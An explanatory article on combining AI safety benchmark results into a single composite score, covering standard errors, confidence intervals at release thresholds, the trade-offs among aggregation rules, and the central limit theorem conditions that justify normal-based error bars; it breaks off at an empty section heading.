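# Combining safety measurements into one AI safety score, and when normal-distribution statistics apply to it

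## What a composite safety score is and where a normal distribution might enter

A composite safety score is a single number that summarises several measurements of how safely an AI system behaves. Developers, auditors and research groups test a language model on behaviours such as refusing to help with a crime and telling the truth. They then combine the results to rank models or check one model against a required level. Some publish the score with an error bar, which is usually calculated with the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve of elementary statistics. The error bar shows how precise the measurement is. Estimating how much harm the system could do in total takes other data.

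*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 language models through five tests and combined each model's results into one composite score. Each test is a *component*, one of the measurements that enter the composite. A single question, prompt or task within a test is an *item*. SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests, has 100 items, and BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, has 58,492. The *aggregator* is the rule that turns the components into one number. HELM Safety uses the plain mean of the five scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so one item in SimpleSafetyTests moves the composite about 585 times as much as one item in BBQ.

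The choice of aggregator can greatly change the composite score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists a mean of 0.84 for the five scores of xAI's model Grok-4. Taking the minimum instead would have given 0.40, the model's score on HarmBench, a test that includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Another composite, the Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at the time, 33.6. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded companies instead of models. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domains. The top company, Anthropic, scored 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The components of this index are human judgements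 and contain no items in the sense above, so an error bar would have to come from disagreement among the experts.

### A five-test example and its standard error

An invented model makes the statistics easier to follow. Its evaluators ran five tests and gave each the same weight:

| Test | Score | Items | Variance of the score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request refusal | 0.95 | 400 | 0.000119 | 0.011 |
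| Jailbreak resistance | 0.80 | 200 | 0.000800 | 0.028 |
| Truthfulness | 0.70 | 800 | 0.000263 | 0.016 |
| Safe conduct in agent tasks | 0.90 | 40 | 0.002250 | 0.047 |
| Answering benign requests | 0.85 | 300 | 0.000425 | 0.021 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. In an agent task, the model takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, instead of only replying. Every item is pass or fail, and each score is the share of items passed. The composite score is the mean of the five scores, (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 5 = 0.84.

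The last two columns describe how much the scores vary by chance. If the evaluators wrote 400 new harmful requests of the same kind, the model might refuse 376 or 384 of them instead of 380. *Variance*, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, measures this variation. For one pass-or-fail item with pass probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which for refusal is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, so the refusal score has a variance of 0.0475 / 400, or about 0.000119. Its square root, about 0.011, is the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation the score would have if the evaluators repeated the measurement on fresh samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of items with every test score.

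To combine the five tests into the composite, an evaluator needs to know whether the tests' errors are related. *Correlation* measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0 when a high error on one test is matched equally often by a high or a low error on the other, and positive when both tests tend to be too high or too low at once. A shared grader could produce a positive correlation. In HELM Safety, the same two language models judge the answers on four of the five tests, and if they are lenient on one, they may be lenient on the other three.

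Suppose for now that the errors in the example are independent, which makes every correlation zero. The variances then add, each multiplied by the square of its weight, here 1/25:

variance of the composite = (0.000119 + 0.000800 + 0.000263 + 0.002250 + 0.000425) / 25 ≈ 0.000154

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.012. The 40-item agent test accounts for 58% of the variance, and the refusal test accounts for 3%.

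### From the standard error to an interval

A *normal distribution* is a symmetric bell curve fully defined by its mean and standard deviation. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within 1.96. The number of refusals among 400 harmful requests roughly follows such a curve. If the model refuses each request with probability 0.95, the mean is 380 refusals and the standard deviation is 4.4, so about 95% of repeated tests would produce between 371 and 389 refusals.

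If the error of the composite score also follows a normal curve, the evaluators can report a *confidence interval*, a range computed from the data by a method meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated evaluations. The true value here is the average of the five pass rates the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar items. The standard 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for the invented model is 0.84 ± 0.024, or 0.816 to 0.864.

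The *bootstrap* estimates the same scatter by computer. For the refusal test, a program draws 400 results at random from the 400 observed, putting each back before the next draw, and computes the score of this artificial sample. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the 2,000 scores is near 0.011, the value the formula gave, and the range that holds their middle 95% can serve as a 95% confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average of many items and would reserve it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

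*Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but this has to be checked. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, checked it for a composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness. They simulated data for which they knew the true score, in nine scenarios with 1,000 repetitions each. When they bootstrapped the three components separately, treating their errors as independent, coverage of the nominal 95% interval ranged from 80.2% to 99.8% across scenarios. When they used the same resampled cases for all three components, coverage stayed between 94.1% and 97.1%.

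### Why the interval matters at a threshold

Suppose the developer of the invented model has promised to release it only if its composite score is at least 0.82. The measured score of 0.84 is above that threshold, but the interval begins at 0.816, so the results are compatible with a true score slightly below 0.82. If the true score were exactly 0.82, the evaluators would measure 0.84 or more in about 5% of repetitions.

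If only a shortfall matters, a two-sided interval is arguably too strict. A one-sided 95% lower limit uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and comes to 0.8196, which also misses the threshold, by less than a thousandth. The decision therefore depends on whether the promise was about the measured score or its lower limit. Sokolov and colleagues treat any comparison of an estimated score with a set threshold as a statistical decision, and reporting only 0.84 hides the need for one.

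The table also shows that adding agent tasks would help more than adding refusal items. Increasing the refusal test from 400 items to 4,000 would leave the two-sided interval almost unchanged, at ± 0.024. If the pass rates held, increasing the agent test from 40 tasks to 91 would be enough to bring the lower end above 0.82. Agent tasks tend to be expensive to build and run, which is presumably why an evaluator would have only 40.

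### Four things "the score is normal" can mean

The interval above used a normal curve for one purpose. People who say a safety score "is normal", or object that it isn't, may be referring to any of four claims.

**The sampling error of a test mean is normal.** The standard interval depends on this claim, but it does not require normal components. Each item in the example is scored 0 or 1, which is far from a bell curve. The normal shape comes from adding up many items. By the central limit theorem, a family of results about sums of random quantities, such a sum is close to normal under certain conditions. The main ones are that no single term contributes much of the variance (the negligibility condition) and that rare large deviations contribute almost none of it (the Lindeberg condition). The sum is over the 1,740 items, so having only five tests is not a problem.

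Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept normal-theory intervals for benchmarks with thousands of items but found them usually far too narrow on small, specialised ones. By that standard, the 40-item agent test is the weakest part of the example, and it contributes more than half of the composite's variance.

The error also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a hypothetical "super-population" of questions. Under that assumption, the variance comes from which questions were drawn and from the model's inconsistency when it answers the same question twice. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, inconsistency makes up two thirds of the variance, and asking every question twice cuts the total by a third. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes two possible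 targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of one of its reports. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for variation in the choice of questions even when the questions are fixed. For a release decision, generalized accuracy is the sensible target, because users will ask questions that are not in the test.

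**The chosen tests are a sample from a population of possible tests.** The interval of ± 0.024 does not depend on this claim, because it treats the five tests as fixed and does not extend to any other test. If the evaluators had picked their tests at random from a large population of safety tests, the relevant spread would be among the five scores, whose standard deviation is 0.096. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.043, about three and a half times the earlier standard error. The usual interval for five observations would then run from about 0.72 to 0.96. With so small a sample, this interval does assume that scores in the population of tests follow a normal distribution.

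In practice, it is hard to defend treating the benchmarks as a random sample. Kaiyom and colleagues chose their five so that each would represent a distinct risk and the set would cover as many risks as possible. That is a reasonable way to build a test battery, but it is not random sampling. They add that HELM Safety cannot be used to designate a model as safe, because its tests do not cover all risks. A standard error computed from the five scores would not account for the risks left out.

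**Scores are normally distributed across models.** Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists the average scores of eight models on AIR-Bench, a test that follows risk categories in regulations and company policies. The scores range from 0.40 to 0.93, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. This standard deviation measures how much the eight models differ, so it would stay about the same if each model answered ten times as many questions, although the sampling error of each model's score would shrink.

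Eight models are too few to show the shape of a distribution, but scores on easy tests are clearly not normally distributed. All six models with HELM Safety results in the institute's November 2025 sheet scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, and two of them scored the maximum. A normal curve centered near the maximum would extend to impossible scores above it. Whether the invented model clears 0.82 doesn't depend on normality across models, but normality matters to researchers who infer an underlying trait from many test results, because their statistical models often assume that the trait is normally distributed among the systems tested.

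Correlation also has a second meaning at this level. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety (2026)* reports a correlation of −0.56 across models between TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, and another safety benchmark, AHB, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This correlation describes how models differ, and the measurement errors of the two tests could still be independent.

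The sampling error of a pass rate gives no support to the claim that total harm is normally distributed. Suppose two models each comply with 20 of the 400 harmful requests. Each of the first model's 20 answers does one unit of harm. For the second model, 19 answers do one unit each and the last does 10,000. Both models score 0.95 with a standard error of 0.011, but their total harms are 20 and 10,019. A pass rate counts all failures equally, so neither the rate nor its error bar reflects how much harm each failure does. If the sizes of the harms have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more likely than under a normal curve, a single incident can do more harm than all the others combined.

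Most safety benchmarks don't measure how severe a failure is. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail proportions, while only 36 distinguish levels of severity. They also point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. When they combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often dangerous requests arrive in real use, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

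## Rules for combining components into one number

Two rules for combining scores can rank the same models differently even when every component score is exact. The choice between them depends mostly on whether good results on one test should make up for bad results on another, and more data doesn't settle that.

### Means and minima

Let x₁, x₂, …, xₖ be a model's component scores and w₁, w₂, …, wₖ their weights, which add up to 1. The *weighted arithmetic mean* is

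w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

In a weighted average, strength on one component can fully offset weakness on another. With equal weights, a model that loses ten points on jailbreak resistance and gains ten on truthfulness keeps the same composite score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), written mainly for people who build country rankings, points out that these weights are exchange rates between components, although people who set them tend to think of them as degrees of importance.

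The *weighted geometric mean* multiplies the scores, each raised to the power of its weight:

x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ

The *geometric mean* is found by averaging the logarithms of the component scores and converting the result back to the original scale. A high score only partly offsets a low one, because losing a point lowers the composite more when the score is already low. A single score of zero makes the composite zero. The *minimum* is the lowest component score, so high scores on other components cannot offset it.

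For the invented model with its five tests, the arithmetic and geometric means barely differ, because the scores are fairly close together. They separate if the score for safe conduct in agent tasks falls from 0.90 to 0.30:

| Aggregator | Agent score 0.90 | Agent score 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 0.835 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The model now falls below the developer's threshold of 0.82 under all three rules. With the arithmetic mean, it could still pass without a higher agent score, because perfect scores on the other four tests would raise the composite to 0.86. With the geometric mean, those perfect scores would raise it to only 0.79, and even then the agent score would have to reach at least 0.37 for the model to pass.

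The handbook also compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The OECD and JRC say a geometric mean gives countries an incentive to improve their worst indicator, because that raises their score the most.

All three rules belong to the family of power means. A power mean raises each score to a power r, takes the weighted mean, then takes the r-th root. Setting r to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, and the minimum as r goes to minus infinity. An evaluator who finds the geometric mean too lenient and the minimum too strict can choose a negative r. For example, setting r to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which lowers the invented model's score from 0.83 to 0.61.

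The minimum seems the natural choice for safety because one serious weakness may be enough to cause harm. But the lowest score may come from the hardest test instead of the most dangerous behaviour. The invented model's minimum is its truthfulness score of 0.70, but 0.70 on a hard truthfulness test may be less worrying than 0.90 on agent tasks, where one failure in ten could delete files. An evaluator can avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each test, subtracting it from the test's score, and requiring the smallest difference to be at least zero.

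Multiplying components is easier to justify when several conditions must hold at once. In *Yuvion LLM*, Alibaba's Yuvion Team (2026) tested content-safety models against rewritten versions of harmful texts. A rewrite that gets past the model is harmless if it no longer carries the original meaning, so the team multiplied the bypass success rate by a score for how well the meaning survived. This way, a high value on one factor can't make up for a zero on the other. A lower product indicates a more robust model.

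### Changing the scale of a component

Component scores often come in different units, such as pass rates, ratings and severity grades. In an arithmetic mean, multiplying one component by ten multiplies its influence by ten, which can change the ranking. Adding a constant to a component shifts every composite by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

An evaluator can rescale a component without noticing. Suppose a test has 70 problems and every leading model solves the same 30. Dropping those 30 multiplies the differences between the leading models' scores by 70/40, or 1.75. If the test keeps its weight in the arithmetic mean, it has 1.75 times as much influence on how those models rank.

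With the geometric mean, multiplying a component by a constant multiplies every model's composite by the same factor, so the order of the models stays the same, but adding a constant can change it. Fleming and Wallace applied this property to computer benchmarks in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). Engineers usually divided a machine's running times by those of a reference machine and took the arithmetic mean of the ratios. They showed that the result of this method depends on which machine is the reference.

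When failure rates are compared by averaging their ratios, the result can depend on which model is the baseline. Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on one test and 10% on another, and model B has the two rates reversed. With A as the baseline, B's failure ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so B looks about five times worse, but with B as the baseline, A looks about five times worse. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 with either baseline.

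James Smith argued in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that a geometric mean of running times does not predict the total time a machine will need. Similarly, if users send a model the same number of requests of each tested kind, the share on which it fails will equal the arithmetic mean of its failure rates, not the geometric mean.

The geometric mean also depends on whether it combines pass rates or failure rates. If the invented model's refusal score rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the geometric mean of its pass rates rises from 0.835 to 0.842, an increase of less than 1%. The geometric mean of its failure rates falls by 28%, because the failure rate on refusals drops from 5% to 1%. If the model stops failing on refusals, the composite failure rate becomes zero, even though the model still fails 30% of the truthfulness questions. A zero therefore works as a veto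 only when zero is the worst score on the scale.

### Scoring a model against other models

An evaluator can combine components measured in different units by first *standardising* each one. For each component, the evaluator subtracts the mean score of all tested models from a model's score, then divides by the standard deviation of all the models' scores. The result, a z-score, is how many standard deviations the model's score is above or below the mean. The model's composite score is the mean of its z-scores.

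Taking the arithmetic mean of standardized scores still lets a high score on one component fully offset a low score on another. Multiplying a component by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, no longer affects the result. But each model's score now depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.10 on jailbreak resistance and loses by 0.06 on truthfulness, and the standard deviation on both tests is 0.10. A leads by 1.0 standard deviation on the first and trails by 0.6 on the second, so it ranks higher. If a very weak model then joins the comparison and doubles the standard deviation on jailbreak resistance but leaves the one on truthfulness unchanged, A's lead on jailbreak resistance shrinks to 0.5 and B ranks higher, although neither A nor B has changed.

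Standardising also gives more influence to tests on which the models barely differ. If the standard deviation on an easy test of 100 items is 0.03, one item moves a model's score by a third of a standard deviation, even though a one-item difference on that test is mostly noise. On a test with a standard deviation of 0.20, a model would have to gain almost seven percentage points for the same effect.

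Some rules use only the order of the models on each test and ignore how far apart their scores are. The *mean rank* is the average of a model's positions on the tests. The *mean win rate* is the share of other models it beats on a test, averaged over the tests. Without ties, the two produce the same order. Neither changes if a test's scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their order, so an evaluator can combine a pass rate with a rating without deciding how many points of one equal a point of the other. A model can still make up for a low rank on one test with high ranks on others.

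The drawback again appears when a model joins the comparison. Here the invented model, A, faces two rivals:

| Model | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Truthfulness | Agent tasks | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With only A and B compared, A wins three of the five tests, so its win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Adding C leaves A at 0.6 and raises B to 0.7, because A beats C on only three tests while B beats C on all five. The arithmetic means of A and B stay at 0.84 and 0.846.

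No method of combining ranks removes the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved this in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) for elections with three or more candidates. The result applies to benchmarks if we treat tests as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a rule must produce a complete order of the models from any set of test rankings, put model A above model B whenever every test does, and order A and B based only on how the tests order those two. Arrow showed that the only rules meeting these requirements copy the ranking of one fixed test.

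In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to AI benchmarks and found that the more a benchmark's tests differ from one another, the more easily irrelevant changes alter its ranking. This is a drawback for a safety score, which should cover different risks. The theorem doesn't apply to an arithmetic mean of raw scores, because the mean uses the sizes of the differences, but someone then has to justify how much a gain on one test should offset a loss on another.

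The rules compare as follows:

| Aggregator | Can strength offset weakness? | Can rescaling one component change the ranking? | Can adding a model change the order of two others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | Fully | Yes, by multiplying; no, by adding a constant | No |
| Weighted geometric mean | Partly, but never a zero | No, by multiplying; yes, by adding a constant | No |
| Minimum | No | Yes | No |
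| Mean of standardised scores | Fully | No, if the rescaling is linear | Yes |
| Mean rank or win rate | Yes, in places gained | No, if it preserves the order | Yes |

### Standard errors for rules that are not plain sums

The variance formula for the arithmetic mean assumes the composite is a weighted sum. For other smooth rules, statisticians use the *delta method*, which replaces the rule with its tangent at the measured scores. The tangent is a weighted sum in which each component's weight is its slope, or how much the composite changes per unit change in that component. If the errors are independent, the variance of the composite is approximately the sum of the component variances, each multiplied by the square of that component's slope. Correlated errors add covariance terms.

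For a geometric mean G, the slope for component i is wᵢG/xᵢ. With five equal weights and component variances v₁ to v₅, this gives

variance of G ≈ G² × (v₁/x₁² + v₂/x₂² + … + v₅/x₅²) / 25

For the original scores, the geometric mean has a standard error of 0.012, practically the same as the arithmetic mean's. If the agent score is 0.30, the standard error rises to 0.033, about twice the arithmetic mean's 0.017, and the 40-item agent test accounts for 96% of the variance. A geometric mean is most sensitive to its lowest component, so its precision depends heavily on how precisely that component is measured.

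Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, used the delta method on a different quantity. He gave twelve models 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates, and recorded the *attack success rate*, the share of requests with which a model complied. To compare the effect of the templates, he used the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the attack success rate. The slope of this function is 1/(p(1 − p)) and the variance of p is p(1 − p)/n, so the variance of the log-odds comes to 1/(np(1 − p)). The variance of the shift is the sum of the two phases' variances:

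1/(np₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(np₂(1 − p₂))

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the rates were 11.8% and 70.8%, which gives a shift of 2.90 with a standard error of 0.19. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, they were 1.8% and 9.4%, which gives a shift of 1.73 with a standard error of 0.41. The shift is less certain for Gemini, the safer model, because only about seven of its 400 plain requests succeeded. Pal's formula treats the two phases as independent although they share the same requests, which he notes could make the standard error too large or too small.

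The tangent approximates the rule poorly when the rule curves sharply over the range of likely errors. In the five-test example, the geometric mean is 0.41 if the model passes 1 of the 40 agent tasks and 0 if it passes none. A model with a true pass rate of 2% would pass none in about 45% of repetitions. Its composite would not follow a normal distribution, because it would be 0 in those repetitions and around 0.4 or higher in the rest.

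The minimum has a slope of 1 for the lowest component and 0 for the others, so its standard error is that of the lowest score. That is 0.016 in the original example and 0.072 after the agent score falls to 0.30. This method is unreliable when the two lowest components are nearly tied.

### What the composite tends to with many components

As the number of independent components grows, their sum tends to a normal distribution under the conditions of the central limit theorem. Their product, if they are all positive, tends to a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm is approximately normal, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The lognormal curve is skewed, with a longer tail towards high values.

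When the combined score is the minimum of the component scores, extreme value theory can describe its distribution. If the lowest of many independent draws from one distribution, suitably shifted and scaled, approaches a stable shape, that shape is Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. For normal draws it is Gumbel, with the longer tail towards low values. Adding tests also lowers the average minimum, so a model looks less safe even if the new tests are as easy for it as the old ones. For example, if a model has a true pass rate of 0.90 on every test and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest of five measured scores averages about 0.88, and the lowest of a hundred averages about 0.85.

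With five tests, these limits have little practical effect. The geometric mean is about as close to normally distributed as the arithmetic mean, because it is nearly linear over the range of the errors. For the original five scores, the 95% interval for the geometric mean is 0.812 to 0.859 when calculated directly, and 0.812 to 0.860 when calculated on the logarithmic scale and converted back.

Converting scores to z-scores does not make them normally distributed, but people can easily assume it does because statistics courses often teach z-scores together with the normal table. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation shifts and rescales a distribution but keeps its shape. Of Pal's twelve models, five had attack success rates between 51% and 71% under jailbreak templates, five had rates between 9% and 17%, and two fell between the groups. As z-scores, the first five lie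 between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second five between −1.1 and −0.8, so the distribution still has two humps. There is therefore no basis here for using a normal table to read a z-score of 1.4 as "higher than 92% of models".

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index measures capability, not safety, but its rules are unusually well documented. Artificial Analysis is a firm that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out version 5.0.1, of November 2026, a weighted arithmetic mean of nine evaluations in four categories that count for 25% each:

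| Category | Evaluation | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% |
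| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% |

High category scores offset low ones considerably in practice. Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 in total, with 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. A model scoring 26 in every category would have the same total. Mistral Large 4's total would be 23.7 with the geometric mean of the four category scores and 13.0 with the minimum.

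AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes two components to the total, accuracy with a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucinations with a weight of 5%. A model can therefore hallucinate more and keep the same total if its accuracy rises by half a point for every point its hallucination rate rises.

In some evaluations, good work on one part of a task can't make up for a failure on another. In AutomationBench-AA, where models do office work across several apps, a task scores zero if the model breaks any guardrail, however much of the work it completed. FrontierCode gives zero to a code change that fails any blocking check. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 criteria per task. A model that met each criterion independently with probability 0.95 would pass about half of the tasks. The index then averages these scores, so a model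 can still make up for broken guardrails with good results on physics problems.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The firm converts this rating to a component score with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, limited to between 0 and 1. One hundred Elo points add 0.05 to the component and 0.75 points to the index, which runs from 0 to 100. The divisor of 2000 acts as a second weight, since dividing by 1000 would double the effect. New models don't alter old totals, because the firm fixes the range and freezes each model's rating when the model joins. Raschka notes that the published rating can change later, so the average of the category scores he shows may differ slightly from the official total.

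The table allows a rough estimate of the index's sampling error, leaving out AA-Briefcase, whose rating needs a different calculation. The estimate treats the tasks as independent random draws and assumes the greatest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have. The standard error of the index is then at most about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±3 points. FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench evaluations and CritPt hold half of the weight but contribute about 95% of this variance, because each has only 40 to 132 tasks. The firm runs every task in these four evaluations three or five times, which reduces only the part of the error that comes from a model's inconsistency between runs.

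Changes in method can matter as much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the language models that grade answers in August, most totals moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) had also shifted the weights towards agentic tasks in June, and until September the four categories counted for 34%, 24%, 24% and 18%. With those weights, Mistral Large 4's current category scores would give a total of 27.2 instead of 26.0. Both sets of weights are choices, and the sampling error does not include the difference between the totals they produce. The firm's Progress Index estimates general capability with item response theory, a latent-factor method, instead of a fixed weighted mean, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

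### A geometric mean with built-in zeros

Pal's jailbreak study also includes a composite safety score, the geometric mean of four sub-scores: the attack success rate under jailbreak templates, the rate of confused replies, the rise in attack success caused by the templates, and the gap between attack success rates for cybercrime requests and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Pal rescaled each sub-score so that the worst of the twelve models received 0 and the best received 100, a method known as *min-max scaling*. He offers the composite as a description of each model's profile, not as a calibrated measure.

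Min-max scaling gives the worst model on each sub-score a 0, and the geometric mean then makes that model's composite 0, even if it is best on the other three sub-scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B was worst on attack success and on confused replies, so it scores 0. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 100, which means only that it was the best of the twelve models. It still complied with 9.4% of the requests in jailbreak templates.

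These scores also depend on which other models are tested. Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20, but with the same answers it would have scored 0 if Pal had left out Qwen2.5-0.5B, because it would then have had the highest attack success rate of the remaining eleven models. The scaling can also make error bars misleading. In repeated samples of requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B would be worst on at least one component almost every time and score 0 again, so its composite would seem to have almost no error. Fixed end points, such as the 500 and 2,500 that Artificial Analysis uses for its Elo ratings, would avoid both problems.

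Two of the four sub-scores, the attack success rate and the rise caused by the templates, carry nearly the same information. Pal reports a correlation of 0.996 between them across the models, so the composite counts attack success twice. According to the OECD and JRC handbook, when two indicators measure the same thing, that thing receives the sum of their weights. Attack success therefore receives half of the total weight instead of a quarter. Dropping the rise would lift the score of Mixtral-8x7B, which did poorly on both, from about 58 to about 62.

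Another reason to doubt the cybercrime gap as a component is that it measures how evenly a model complies across categories, not how often. DeepSeek-V3 complied with 14.8% of the cybercrime requests and 6.3% of the weapons-related ones, a gap of 8.5 points. Phi-3.5-mini complied with 30.4% and 27.3%, a gap of 3.1 points. DeepSeek-V3 was safer in both categories, but Pal's scaling gives it a lower sub-score, about 77 compared with about 94 for Phi-3.5-mini.

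## When a sum of independent measurements is close to normal

The interval of ± 0.024 for the invented model relies on the composite's error being roughly normal. That error is a sum of 1,740 small errors, one per item. An item's error is its result minus its pass probability, divided by five times the number of items in its test. The versions of the central limit theorem below all require these errors to be independent, and correlated errors need separate treatment.

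### Terms with the same distribution

In the classical theorem, X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ². For every number x,

P((X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ) / (σ√n) ≤ x) → Φ(x) as n grows

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x. The draws can come from a distribution of any shape, but its variance must be finite, which rules out some heavy-tailed harms.

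The pass-or-fail case is the oldest. *A Probabilistic Proof of the Lindeberg-Feller Central Limit Theorem* (Goldstein, 2023) traces it to Abraham de Moivre in 1733. This case alone covers the refusal test, provided the 400 requests are independent draws from one population.

The classical theorem doesn't cover the composite because its terms have different weights, such as 1/200 for an agent task and 1/4,000 for a truthfulness question. It also doesn't cover a single test if the evaluators want to know the model's accuracy on exactly the questions in that test, because each question has its own pass probability and the terms therefore have different distributions.

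### Terms with different distributions

The Finnish mathematician Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg published a version for unequal terms in 1922. Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be independent errors with mean zero, and let s² be the sum of their variances, so that s is the standard deviation of the total. The *Lindeberg condition* is that, for every ε > 0,

(1/s²) × Σ E[Yᵢ² ; |Yᵢ| > εs] → 0 as n grows

The expression E[Yᵢ² ; |Yᵢ| > εs] is the average of Yᵢ², counting Yᵢ² as zero whenever |Yᵢ| ≤ εs. The left side is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from single terms deviating by more than ε times the total's standard deviation. If this share approaches zero as n grows, for every positive ε, the distribution of (Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/s approaches the standard normal.

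The condition implies negligibility, meaning that no term can keep a fixed share of the variance as n grows. This is because deviations smaller than εs contribute at most ε²s² to any one term's variance, and larger deviations contribute a vanishing share of s².

The condition is easy to check for pass-or-fail items. Goldstein shows that it holds whenever all the terms stay within one fixed bound, as pass-or-fail scores do, and the variance of their sum grows without limit. Once εs exceeds the bound, no term can deviate that far, so the left side is zero.

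The condition describes a sequence of ever larger sums, but an evaluator can still calculate its left side for the single sum in an evaluation. In the five-test example, the largest possible deviation from a single item is a failed agent task, which puts the composite 0.0045, or 0.36 standard errors, below its expected value. The left side is therefore zero for ε = 0.4 but 53% for ε = 0.3. With 400 agent tasks instead of 40, no item could deviate by more than 0.1 standard errors.

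### Lyapunov's condition and Feller's converse

Aleksandr Lyapunov's earlier condition is often easier to use because it doesn't involve ε. In its most common form, it requires that

L = Σ E|Yᵢ|³ / s³ → 0 as n grows

Lyapunov's condition implies Lindeberg's. Whenever |Yᵢ| exceeds εs, Yᵢ² is smaller than |Yᵢ|³/(εs), so the left side of Lindeberg's condition is at most L/ε. But Lyapunov's condition requires finite third moments, and some sums that fail it still satisfy Lindeberg's. For the five-test example, L is 0.21.

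Neither condition is necessary. Goldstein gives the example of a sum whose first term is normal and always contributes the same share of the variance, while the remaining terms satisfy the Lindeberg condition. The first term makes the full sum violate that condition for every n. The total still approaches a normal distribution because the sum of the remaining terms does, and a sum of independent normal quantities is normal.

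William Feller and Paul Lévy independently proved a converse that excludes such cases. If the largest single share of the variance tends to zero and the sum approaches a normal distribution, the Lindeberg condition must hold (*Classical and non-classical central limit theorems for random sums*, 2023). So if the largest share tends to zero but the condition fails, the sum does not approach the normal curve with variance s².

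### Lindeberg's replacement proof

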